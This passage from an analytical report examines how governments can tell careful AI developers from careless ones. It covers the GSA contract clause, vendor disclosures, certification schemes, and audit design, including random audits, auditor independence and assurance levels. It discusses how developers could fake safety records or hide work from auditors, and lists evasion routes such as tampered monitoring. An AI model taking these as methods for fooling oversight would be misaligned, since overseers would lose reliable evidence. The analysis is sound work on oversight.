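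Contractors liked the second draft better but wanted further changes. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed its treatment of intellectual property and foreign ownership. But it called the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and asked for a phased timetable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, including objections to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data instead of the model's author.

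GSA accepted much of this. The final flow-down depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data, as Nvidia had proposed. Contractors need not impose the foreign-control requirements on fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but open-weight models are not exempt. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had suggested a test for when records of the government's AI use reveal how it works, and the final text contains a definition much like hers. GSA went ahead with the rule even though Palantir had asked it to withdraw it. PSC had wanted a phased timetable, but the clause became mandatory for new contracts three weeks after publication.

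Some late changes made the terms stricter. The June draft let the government suspend a system only until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems. The final text removes that limit. It also replaces "due diligence" in vetting subcontractors with "best efforts".

The most contentious term, which had little to do with care, came from a 2025 executive order requiring agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft turned these into contract duties of truthfulness and political neutrality, and a supplier that failed them could lose the contract and have to pay for decommissioning. GSA cut the list from the final clause. Suppliers must now make their models admit uncertainty, and must use "reasonable efforts" to make them accurate and objective. "Hallelujah," Tillipman told Will, calling the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.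 Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries about the tests for "unsolicited ideological content", because people will disagree about what counts as ideological.

Her worry also matters for screening. If neither a careful nor a careless developer can predict which answers an official will consider ideological, the vague standard puts both at risk, much as an error-prone auditor would. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final wording leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

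### May a supplier's own policies still limit use?

Two terms in the March draft would have put some careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones. One gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers that training produces). A developer that forbids certain uses because it considers its model too unreliable for them would have had to give up either the policy or the contract, while a developer with no usage policy could have signed without giving up anything. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the same issue in early 2026.

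The June draft narrowed the licence from its March form, and PSC counted this among the draft's improvements. It is less clear whether the ban on refusals survived. Will's account of the final clause does not list it, but a news report could easily leave out a term that GSA had only softened. Wiley reports that the final clause also overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service wherever they conflict with it. If the clause no longer guarantees use for every lawful purpose, a policy against one particular use may not conflict with it, and the override would not apply.

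A buyer that wants to select careful developers should leave out such a ban, because it could drive away developers that value their usage policies and leave only bidders that lose nothing by accepting it. A disclosure term could have a similar effect if careful but secretive firms refuse it.

### How other governments approach it

The European Union has voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a group of public buyers backed by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. The full version requires a supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. This audit requirement comes closer than the GSA clause to the audit term in the benefits example, since an auditor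 can examine how the developer works as well as how the product behaves. But the model clauses leave liability and payment to the main contract, so if that contract has weak remedies, the authority will have a strong right to inspect a supplier but few ways to penalize one that fakes good behavior.

Other governments focus on disclosure before a contract is awarded. In 2024 California began requiring bidders to declare any generative AI in their offers and describe it on a state form. British procurement guidance from the same year includes suggested questions about AI for buyers to put to bidders. Buyers get these answers early enough to use them in choosing a supplier, unlike reports made during the contract. But a careless developer can declare that its product contains AI as easily as a careful one can, so declarations mostly help buyers identify which bids need a closer look.

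### Which terms could tell developers apart?

A contract term can help separate careful developers from careless ones if complying costs the careless ones more, the agency can check compliance, and a breach is expensive. The main GSA terms meet these conditions unevenly.

| Term | Dearer for a careless developer? | Can the agency check it? | Does a breach cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Slightly, since they are cheap to write | Only against other evidence | Little, unless someone proves them false |
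| Records of an agent's steps | Often cheaper, since it keeps fewer | Yes, where records exist | Little, while the supplier is making efforts |
| Government tests of the live system | Yes, if careful work improves the results | Yes, directly | Yes, through suspension or termination |
| Seven-day notice of weaker safeguards | No, since it may never notice the change | Only by testing before and after | Yes, if the agency finds the change |
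| 72-hour notice of a violation | Yes if it is honest, no if it keeps quiet | Rarely | Yes, if the violation comes out |
| Vetting of subcontractors | Slightly | Mostly on paper | Little, since breach is hard to prove |
| Access to a replacement model | No | Yes, at once | Little, since only reasonable efforts are due |

Government testing is the best screen of these terms because the agency doesn't have to rely on the supplier's claims. It works only if careful development improves results on the agency's tests and the agency has the staff to run them. Any developer can sign the terms on documents, vetting and replacement models with little risk.

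The seven-day notice could even make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers each release an update that makes their claim readers flag foreign surnames more often. One tests every release, finds the fault and has to report it within seven days. The other doesn't test, so it finds nothing and has nothing to report. An official comparing their files would see a reported fault in the first and none in the second. The duty to supply an agent's records has the same weakness, because a developer whose system records less has less to hand over.

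Combining the notice with the government's own tests largely solves this problem. If the agency runs the same set of claims through each system every month, it will see the change in both and know that only the first developer reported it. The agency still can't tell whether the second developer hid the fault or never looked for it, but it doesn't want a supplier that does either. The final clause gives agencies the right to both notice and testing. It would be more useful for screening if it also required them to test on a schedule.

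### What a breach costs

The 25% cap limits the only payment that the clause itself is known to require when a contract is ended for cause. In the basic model, a contract leaves the developer 100 before the costs of the clause, and convincing records cost 5 to fake. Suppose the whole order is worth 500, so the cap is 125. If the agency has built the claim reader deep into its payment system, removing it might cost 300. An audit would then have to catch 42% of fakes to deter a careless developer, compared with 24% without the cap.

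For many LLM products, the developer's liability would never reach the cap. An agency can drop a chatbot it uses over the internet at little cost, and if decommissioning costs only 10, the audit must catch 86% of fakes with or without a cap. Liability depends on the agency's costs, not on how badly the developer behaved, so the penalty is small for the products that are easiest to replace.

Suppliers still have a fair argument for the cap. If auditors wrongly find one careful developer in ten in breach, the uncapped liability of 300 plus the lost contract would cost a careful developer 40 on average. The cap reduces this to 22.5. The right to suspend at any time weakens that protection, because an agency may use it without finding a breach. If agencies suspend systems for budgetary or political reasons, careful developers will bear the loss as often as careless ones and will raise their prices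 or decline to bid.

The heaviest penalties are outside the clause. Under the rules in Koses's memo, GSA staff refer serious contract improprieties and performance deficiencies to the official who decides on debarment, and deficiencies that persist or affect several contracts may be grounds for debarment. Possible fraud goes to GSA's inspector general. A firm facing debarment has 30 days to respond and can ask for a formal finding on disputed facts. The prospect of exclusion probably matters far more than a quarter of one order to a developer that depends on federal work. It matters much less to a developer whose customers are mostly private.

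Koses's memo also bars GSA's regulations from requiring a certification, a formal assurance from the supplier, unless a federal statute allows it. That may be why the final clause, in Zava's account, requires written documentation that government data was deleted, while the March draft told suppliers to "certify" the deletion. The change may improve screening if the agency insists on a detailed record, because inventing a list of deleted files and backups is harder than signing a false assurance.

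### Who would refuse to sign?

Because the clause is compulsory and much the same for everyone, a developer reveals something about itself only by declining to bid. The March draft let the parties to an individual order revise some terms, including those on data rights and changes to the model, but not those on documentation, incident reporting or government testing. A more open developer might have wanted to offer more than its rivals on the last three.

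Some firms may stay away. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the final clause could still hamper technology companies' participation in the public market. But companies and their associations objected most strongly to the terms on data ownership, open-source models and political neutrality, and to the reach of the flow-down. A firm that declines for one of these reasons may be protecting its intellectual property or may use a foreign component. The agency would learn about the firm's business model but very little about how carefully it tests. If the firms that resent the testing terms sign anyway because they expect few tests, the clause will have selected firms for something other than careful testing.

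An agency can get more out of the same terms by asking bidders to demonstrate compliance before award. Zava advises private buyers to run a benchmark on the live service during a pilot, retrieve one of the agent's records and check what is missing, and ask for the format of the deletion record before signing. A federal agency could name similar demonstrations in the solicitation and score them. A developer that already keeps good records could produce a complete record in an afternoon, while one that planned to rely on "best efforts" after award would have to build the record-keeping function first or submit a visibly weaker bid.

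## Do disclosures and certificates reveal careful developers?

A careful developer that wants an agency's business has a reason to publish its test results before any contract requires it to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, this incentive alone leads sellers to disclose nearly everything they know about their own quality, a result called unravelling. If it held for AI, an agency could ask every bidder for its records and assume that any bidder that refused had the worst possible record.

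### Why silence should count against a developer

Suppose AI systems come in three qualities, worth $10 million, $7 million and $4 million to the agency, in equal numbers. Each developer knows its own quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. If they all say nothing, the agency pays the average, $7 million. The best developers can raise their price to $10 million by disclosing. The agency then knows that any silent developer has one of the two lower qualities, so it pays silent developers only $5.5 million. The middle developers now have a reason to disclose too, because proof gets them $7 million. Only the worst developers stay silent, so the agency can infer their quality and pays them $4 million.

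This can work even if no developer is honest by nature, but developers must know their own quality, proof of it must be inexpensive and verifiable, and the buyer must mark down those who don't supply it. Each of these conditions can fail when a government buys AI.

If the agency can't check developers' claims, the worst developer can say its system is worth $10 million. All three then make the same claim, and the agency goes back to paying $7 million.

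Disclosure may also be expensive. Suppose the agency can check everything, but disclosing costs a developer $2 million because competitors will read the same records. The best developer still discloses and keeps $8 million. The middle developer would keep $5 million by disclosing and $5.5 million by staying silent, so it stays silent, and the agency can no longer tell a middling system from a poor one. If disclosure costs more than $3 million, even the best developer has no reason to be the first to disclose.

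Some developers have little to disclose because they build on another company's model and know little about how that company made it. Suppose this is true of half the developers at each quality level. An agency that can't distinguish ignorance from concealment will pay a silent developer $6.25 million, the average value of silent developers' systems. The worst developer can therefore stay silent and collect $2.25 million more than its system is worth.

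Finally, the agency might not penalise silence, perhaps because its scoring rules give the question no weight. If it keeps paying silent developers $7 million, only the best one gains by disclosing. The agency then overpays the others by $1.5 million on average.

### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

American state and local governments have been trying something close to this since 2023, when some of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public organisations as members. AI vendors fill in the Coalition's FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The Coalition keeps a registry of completed sheets, and a vendor has to fill one in to join. Its reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, so each government has to judge the answers itself.

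*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed sheets and reports interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Most of the researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of them scored the sheets independently with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The rubric covers intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial disclosure, and 3 means substantive disclosure.

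Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning a 3. On training data, 22 sheets earned the lowest score, ten earned a 2, and only seven gave a substantive account. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even in the sheets that scored 2, vendors rarely explained where the data came from. For instance, a chatbot for residents was trained on public government webpages and a permit-review tool on old project files, but the permit tool's vendor did not name the municipalities that supplied the files.

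Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave numbers without describing the test behind them, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available data set, so an agency could not have compared two products even if both vendors had answered in good faith. When asked about their approach to responsible AI, many vendors left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

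These vendors had already opted into a scheme built around disclosure, so the rest of the market may well disclose less. But the scores do not show that the vendors were careless. A developer that never tested its system and one that keeps good test results private would both earn a 1, which is pooling in the sense used earlier.

The reasons vendors gave closely match the ways unravelling can fail. Several worried that disclosure would hurt their business. One said public-records laws could put its answers in a competitor's hands, and another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developers had not told them what data went into training.

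Vendors also had little reason to expect to be penalized for being vague. One vendor saw the registry as a way to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some officials encouraged this approach. A city finance specialist, for example, did not want technical detail, only to know how the system solves the problem. So when vendors were asked for performance figures, they sometimes gave marketing claims instead, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report.

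The sheets were still useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, an agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they do. A vendor with no real review process will find it harder to explain what the reviewers do than to say who they are. One official recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question wasn't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the sheets to prompt further questions, and advise the Coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone.

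This advice is sensible, but it has a drawback the study does not discuss. Vendors are more candid when they believe a weak answer won't count against them, but unravelling depends on buyers treating silence as a bad sign. An agency could address this by talking freely with vendors before the solicitation and scoring their answers strictly afterwards. Narrower questions would also help. The researchers suggest studying whether specific requirements, such as New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, draw out better answers than open prompts do. A vendor can answer an open question about "performance" without giving any figures, but if the form requires the rate of wrongly flagged claims in each group of claimants, a missing number is obvious and easy to mark down.

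### Transparency scores and public promises

The large developers that supply the underlying models also disclose less than unravelling would predict. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models and business. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition added questions and scored some companies for the first time. Even so, the scores give no sign that competition is pushing developers to reveal more each year.

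Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the most important companies, all ranked in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The Index suggests that they share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a high one. Their customers may penalise conspicuous secrecy without paying extra for openness. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the Index to update their disclosures scored considerably better, so a buyer that relied on the ranking would be selecting partly for willingness to put effort into reporting.

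Promises have a similar problem. Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and others signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories on public evidence that they had kept those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of the five companies above and Microsoft, and each scored at least 60%.

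It is hard to say what difference between the companies this wide spread reflects. The commitments were often vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so the scorers could count only what companies had chosen to make public. Apple may have done little, or it may have done more than it disclosed. Size does not explain Apple's result, since it is as large as any company on the list. The two rankings also disagree about OpenAI, which had the best record on the commitments but a middling score for transparency, so an agency that consulted only one ranking would form a view of the company that depended on which one it chose. Neither ranking measures how often a developer's systems fail.

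### Badges that attracted the wrong firms

A certificate should be stronger evidence of a developer's care than the developer's own statement because a third party vouches for it. How much stronger depends on which firms apply and how closely the certifier examines them. There is little evidence from AI, but other industries have used such certificates for decades.

Responsible Care is a code of conduct for chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The code contains more than a hundred management practices but sets no limits on emissions. Members assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the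 association had not expelled any member for falling short of the code.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the reports that American plants must file on their toxic emissions. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, then calculated how much more or less each plant emitted than its size and line of business would predict. Firms that emitted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier lines of business, large firms and firms with well-known names.

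After joining the programme, members improved more slowly than other firms. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. The researchers therefore do not conclude that membership did harm. They also acknowledge that members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more fully, in which case the measure would have penalised firms for honest reporting.

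In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts about a firm's other plants to separate the effect of joining the programme from the character of the firms that join. For example, a firm might join because local regulators are putting pressure on its plant in New Jersey, and that pressure does not directly affect what its plant in Louisiana emits. Among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, it increased toxic air pollution by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's average progress. By comparing methods, they also found that the programme mainly attracted firms that had more difficulty cutting pollution.

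Careless firms may want the badge because it is worth more to them than to careful ones. The model in the earlier section assumed instead that a contract is worth the same to both kinds of developer. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible smoke screen that makes different firms look alike to outsiders, and as a kind of insurance against blame after an accident. Suppose membership costs every firm 5, and is worth 3 to a firm that nobody suspects and 10 to one that campaigners are already watching. Only the second firm joins, so a buyer who takes membership as a good sign will always be wrong.

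Online trust seals show the same pattern more starkly. In the 2000s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a seal telling visitors that the site would treat them properly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked the seals against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board Edelman sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware.

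Of 924 popular sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held it and about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor would have done better to treat the seal as a mild warning. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways.

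TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and the applicants paid its fees. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from the public since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The quality of its membership also declined. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of the sites it had certified by mid-1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could exploit until the public noticed.

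TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, because a certifier can improve every site it admits and still attract applicants that are worse than websites in general. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. An agency that relies on a certificate should check that it covers the failures the agency is worried about.

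BBBOnLine, a stricter rival run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although with so few cases the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. But its checks were slow. When Edelman studied it, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

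### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, added an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. The auditor checks that a company has a system for managing its environmental impact but doesn't limit its emissions. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for differences in their past records. Other studies have found weaker effects or none. The favorable results concern what facilities did after certification, so they are evidence that certification improves conduct more than that it identifies firms that were already careful.

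The US Department of Defense has moved towards outside assessment because self-assessment proved unreliable. From the end of 2017, contractors that held certain sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, and the department largely took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. In a later case, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year an outside consultant put the true score at −142. The company did not correct its score in the government's database until June 2023, after investigators had served it with a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

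The department's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, in 2020, would have required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered. Small firms objected to the cost, and a 2021 revision let contractors with the least sensitive information keep assessing themselves, with a senior company official affirming the result every year. Most contractors with more sensitive information will need a certificate from an authorised assessor every three years. The requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025, at first mostly as self-assessment, and the department scheduled wider use of outside certificates for a year later.

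Sellers of Pokémon cards divide in a similar way, though nobody requires them to. A card's price depends on its condition, which eBay buyers can't inspect. A seller can describe the condition for free, pay a professional grader to certify it or make no claim. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analysed 960,029 listings. Sellers graded their own cards in 33% of them and used a professional in 4%. Self-grading was more common for cheap cards and among sellers with good reputations, while professional grading was more common for expensive cards and among sellers with weaker reputations. A better reputation raised the price a seller could get for a self-graded card, but not for a professionally graded one.

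Their model explains the division by what a liar stands to lose. Suppose 30% of cards are good, bad ones are worthless, and a seller caught in a false claim loses 50 in future business. An unlabelled card sells for 30% of the value of a good one, so calling a bad card good gains the seller the other 70%. If a good card is worth less than about 71, this gain is below 50 and buyers can believe the seller. If professional grading costs 20, sellers of good cards will pay for it once a good card is worth more than 100. Between 71 and 100, some sellers of bad cards lie, and buyers only partly believe sellers' claims.

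For an agency, this suggests accepting a developer's own account on small purchases and requiring outside certification on large ones. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction based on how sensitive the information is. But the comparison with cards makes both methods look more reliable than they are. Self-assessment works better for cards because a buyer sees the card within days and can leave bad feedback, whereas a benefits agency may take years to discover that its claim reader treats some claimants unfairly, if it ever does. Certification also works better in the model because no bad card can pass the grader, whereas bad applicants could pass TRUSTe's review.

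ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is the nearest thing to a general certificate for AI developers. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects faults. Outside auditors can certify compliance, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the companies with certificates. Like ISO 14001, it sets no minimum for results. The benefits agency would learn from a certificate that the developer has a process for assessing bias, but not how often the developer's system wrongly flags people with foreign surnames.

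There is little evidence yet on whether certified developers' systems fail less often. Agencies may be relying on certificates anyway. Kuehnert and colleagues found that officials roughly gauge whether a firm's practices are sound by its ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how the firm protects data. No comparable certificate or report covers how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular job. Large firms can also spread the cost of a certificate over more contracts, as they can with a compliance department.

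### When a machine can write the documents

Most of these schemes rely on documents, which AI has made cheap to produce. Suppose a contract is worth 100, and each convincing section of a safety file costs a careless developer 10 to write and a careful one 8, because the careful one already has the facts. The careful developer can prove itself by submitting ten sections, which cost it 80 but would cost a careless developer the full value of the contract. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a section to 2 for the careless developer and 1.9 for the careful one. Ten sections no longer distinguish the two, since either can produce them for 20 or less. To make imitation unprofitable, the careful developer has to submit fifty sections, at a cost of 95 instead of 80, and the agency has to read five times as much.

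Separation survives in that example, though it is harder to achieve. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* shows how it can fail completely. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start paying for it at a lower standard of work than stronger applicants do. Just above that standard, a small improvement can be easier for a weak applicant using AI than for a strong one still working without it, so the improvement doesn't show which applicant is stronger. To stand out, a strong applicant has to produce much better work. If recognition isn't worth the effort and expense, strong and weak applicants submit the same work and the reader can't tell them apart.

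In one of the paper's numerical examples, 80% of applicants are able, and an applicant gains 1 by being judged able instead of unable. When everyone submits the same work, the reader gives everyone the average assessment, which is worth 0.8. An able applicant who stood out would gain only the remaining 0.2 and give up at least 0.33, so nobody tries. If most developers are careful, they may likewise find that proving it isn't worth the trouble, and the careless minority will benefit from the good average.

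In this model, buyers can separate strong applicants from weak ones by using evidence that AI can't help produce, such as a supervised work trial. This works whatever AI can do, if buyers can make the trial so demanding that passing it would cost a weak applicant at least as much as being recognized as strong is worth. For a contract worth 100, a careless developer would have to spend at least 100 to pass. With an easier test, some weak applicants may still imitate the strong ones.

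The price of AI also matters. A single seller of AI assistance can profit from pooling, where strong and weak applicants look alike, and then sets its fees to suit weaker applicants. When two or more sellers offer the same tool, they may charge no more than it costs to run, and at that price applications again reveal each applicant's ability. The second case may be more realistic because developers can already choose among many similar AI models, but careful developers would still have to clear the higher bar.

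Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result with a different model. Workers can buy AI output that employers can't distinguish from the workers' own, at the same price for everyone. There is always an outcome in which employers learn each worker's ability. In that outcome, workers of middling ability do part of the work and buy the rest, and the least able may buy all of it if the price is low enough. The most able buy nothing, but unless AI is very cheap, they work harder than they would without AI because everyone less able submits more.

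This separation is fragile. For workers who buy some of their output, one more unit raises their pay by exactly what it costs, so they don't mind how much they submit. Some of them could therefore submit the same amount and be indistinguishable, and Cetemen and Ozdenoren have to argue for choosing the outcome that separates them. If the output has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay or perhaps a safety file that nobody uses after the award, the reward for ability disappears as the price of AI approaches zero. Everyone ends up with what the least able worker gets, and nobody makes the effort to learn. Similarly, a developer that can buy its risk assessment from a chatbot for a few dollars has less reason to assess the risks itself.

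Hiring already shows some of these effects. According to research that Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite, the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of an employer's reply weakened by half after applicants gained access to an AI writing tool. Employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' work histories.

The FactSheet is likely to become less informative in the same way. At present, officials can infer from a blank field or a broken link that the vendor had no answer ready or did not bother to give one. But a vendor can use a chatbot to fill all 23 boxes in a few minutes with fluent paragraphs about its commitment to testing, and reviewers who check only for completeness will pass every such sheet.

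## Can audits and tests catch a developer that only looks careful?

An audit is harder to fake than a form because the auditor can choose what to ask for after the developer has answered. Suppose a developer tells the benefits agency that it ran 200 tests on its claim reader, but it ran only 100. On a form, it could have a chatbot describe all 200. If an auditor picks five of the tests at random and asks for the raw results, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five never took place. If the developer skipped only one test in ten, checking five tests has a 41% chance of catching this, and checking twenty has an 89% chance.

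A careful developer spends an hour finding the files, but a careless one doesn't know which five the auditor will want, so it must forge the whole archive in advance and make it agree with the system's logs and the bills for computing time. An audit right can therefore still make careless developers do more work than careful ones, even after AI has removed that difference for documents. The percentages hold only if the auditor recognises every forgery, so real detection rates will be lower.

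### Why the agency need not audit everyone

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend modelled a lender that can learn how a borrower's business has done only by paying to inspect it. The lender does not need to inspect borrowers who report good results and pay in full, because borrowers gain nothing by inventing profits they would have to share. It inspects those who say they cannot pay in full, and can save more by inspecting only some of them, at random. David Baron and David Besanko applied similar reasoning to regulated monopolies in 1984. If a regulator lets firms with higher costs charge higher prices, it should audit firms that report high costs, because they are the ones that may gain by lying.

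An agency buying AI should check the statements that make a developer look good. A developer that admits its system wrongly flags 12% of genuine claims is probably not lying to win the contract, so the agency should spend its auditors' time on the developer that reports 1%.

Random selection also lets the agency manage with fewer audits. In the basic model, the agency had to catch 47.5% of fakes when the penalty was 100, and 19% when it was 400. If an audit exposes 95% of the fakes it examines, the agency needs to audit half its contracts in the first case and a fifth in the second. This works only if developers can't predict which contracts the agency will pick. If the agency publishes the list in advance, developers on the other contracts can fake their records without risk. Announcing the date of an audit also helps a developer that is faking, because it has time to fill the gaps in its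 files.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor who finds a problem must also be willing to report it. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

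In the experiment, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

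Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more truthful only under the new one, which suggests that incentives rather than lack of skill had caused the false reports. Plants audited under the new arrangement then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

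A buyer could have learned almost nothing from the old audits. Although 93% of plants passed, at most 44% of those met the particulate limit, compared with about 41% of all plants. If the reform removed four-fifths of the false passes, the share of passing plants that met the limit would rise to about 80%.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements. The results are good evidence on detection and conduct. But the plants couldn't avoid an audit by giving up a contract, so the results don't show which firms would choose an honest audit.

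A later experiment by the same researchers suggests that random inspections can work less well than targeted ones. When the Gujarat regulator made extra inspections of randomly chosen plants, pollution barely fell. The researchers estimated that the same number of inspections cut pollution about three times as much when the regulator chose the plants, because officials already had a good idea of which ones polluted most. An agency that receives complaints about a claim reader should probably follow them up and keep a few random audits so that no developer feels safe.

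### Would the same reform work for AI?

AI auditing starts from much the same position as auditing in Gujarat did. Safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by developers or by assessors they have selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a new body to accredit and fund assessors. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI assessors also rely on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. Paying assessors from a central pool would not remove that dependence, so an AI version of the reform would need to guarantee access as well as fees.

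The small number of auditors also makes it hard to assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models. If three organisations can examine a particular risk and two have recently advised the developer, only one is left, so the choice can't be random. Random assignment may be more practical for ordinary vendors, such as the firms that sell claim readers, because their auditors need less specialised skills.

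Repeat measurements are also useful only if the thing being measured stays much the same. A chimney in Gujarat changed little in a few weeks, but a developer may change its AI system several times in that period. A second auditor can check the first auditor's results only if the developer keeps a copy of the version the first one tested.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies and pools run by regulators as alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, but don't recommend a particular option. A government could fund a pool from its own purchases. If it spent $200 million a year on AI and set aside 1%, the pool would have $2 million, enough for four audits at $500,000 each.

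### How much does an AI auditor need to see?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor trusts much of what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Assurance | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What can still get past | Rough cost |
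|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the developer's interface and a few internal papers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Anything the developer hides on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, test logs and staff | Sloppy work; policies that staff ignore; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
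| High | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs the developer did not disclose | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

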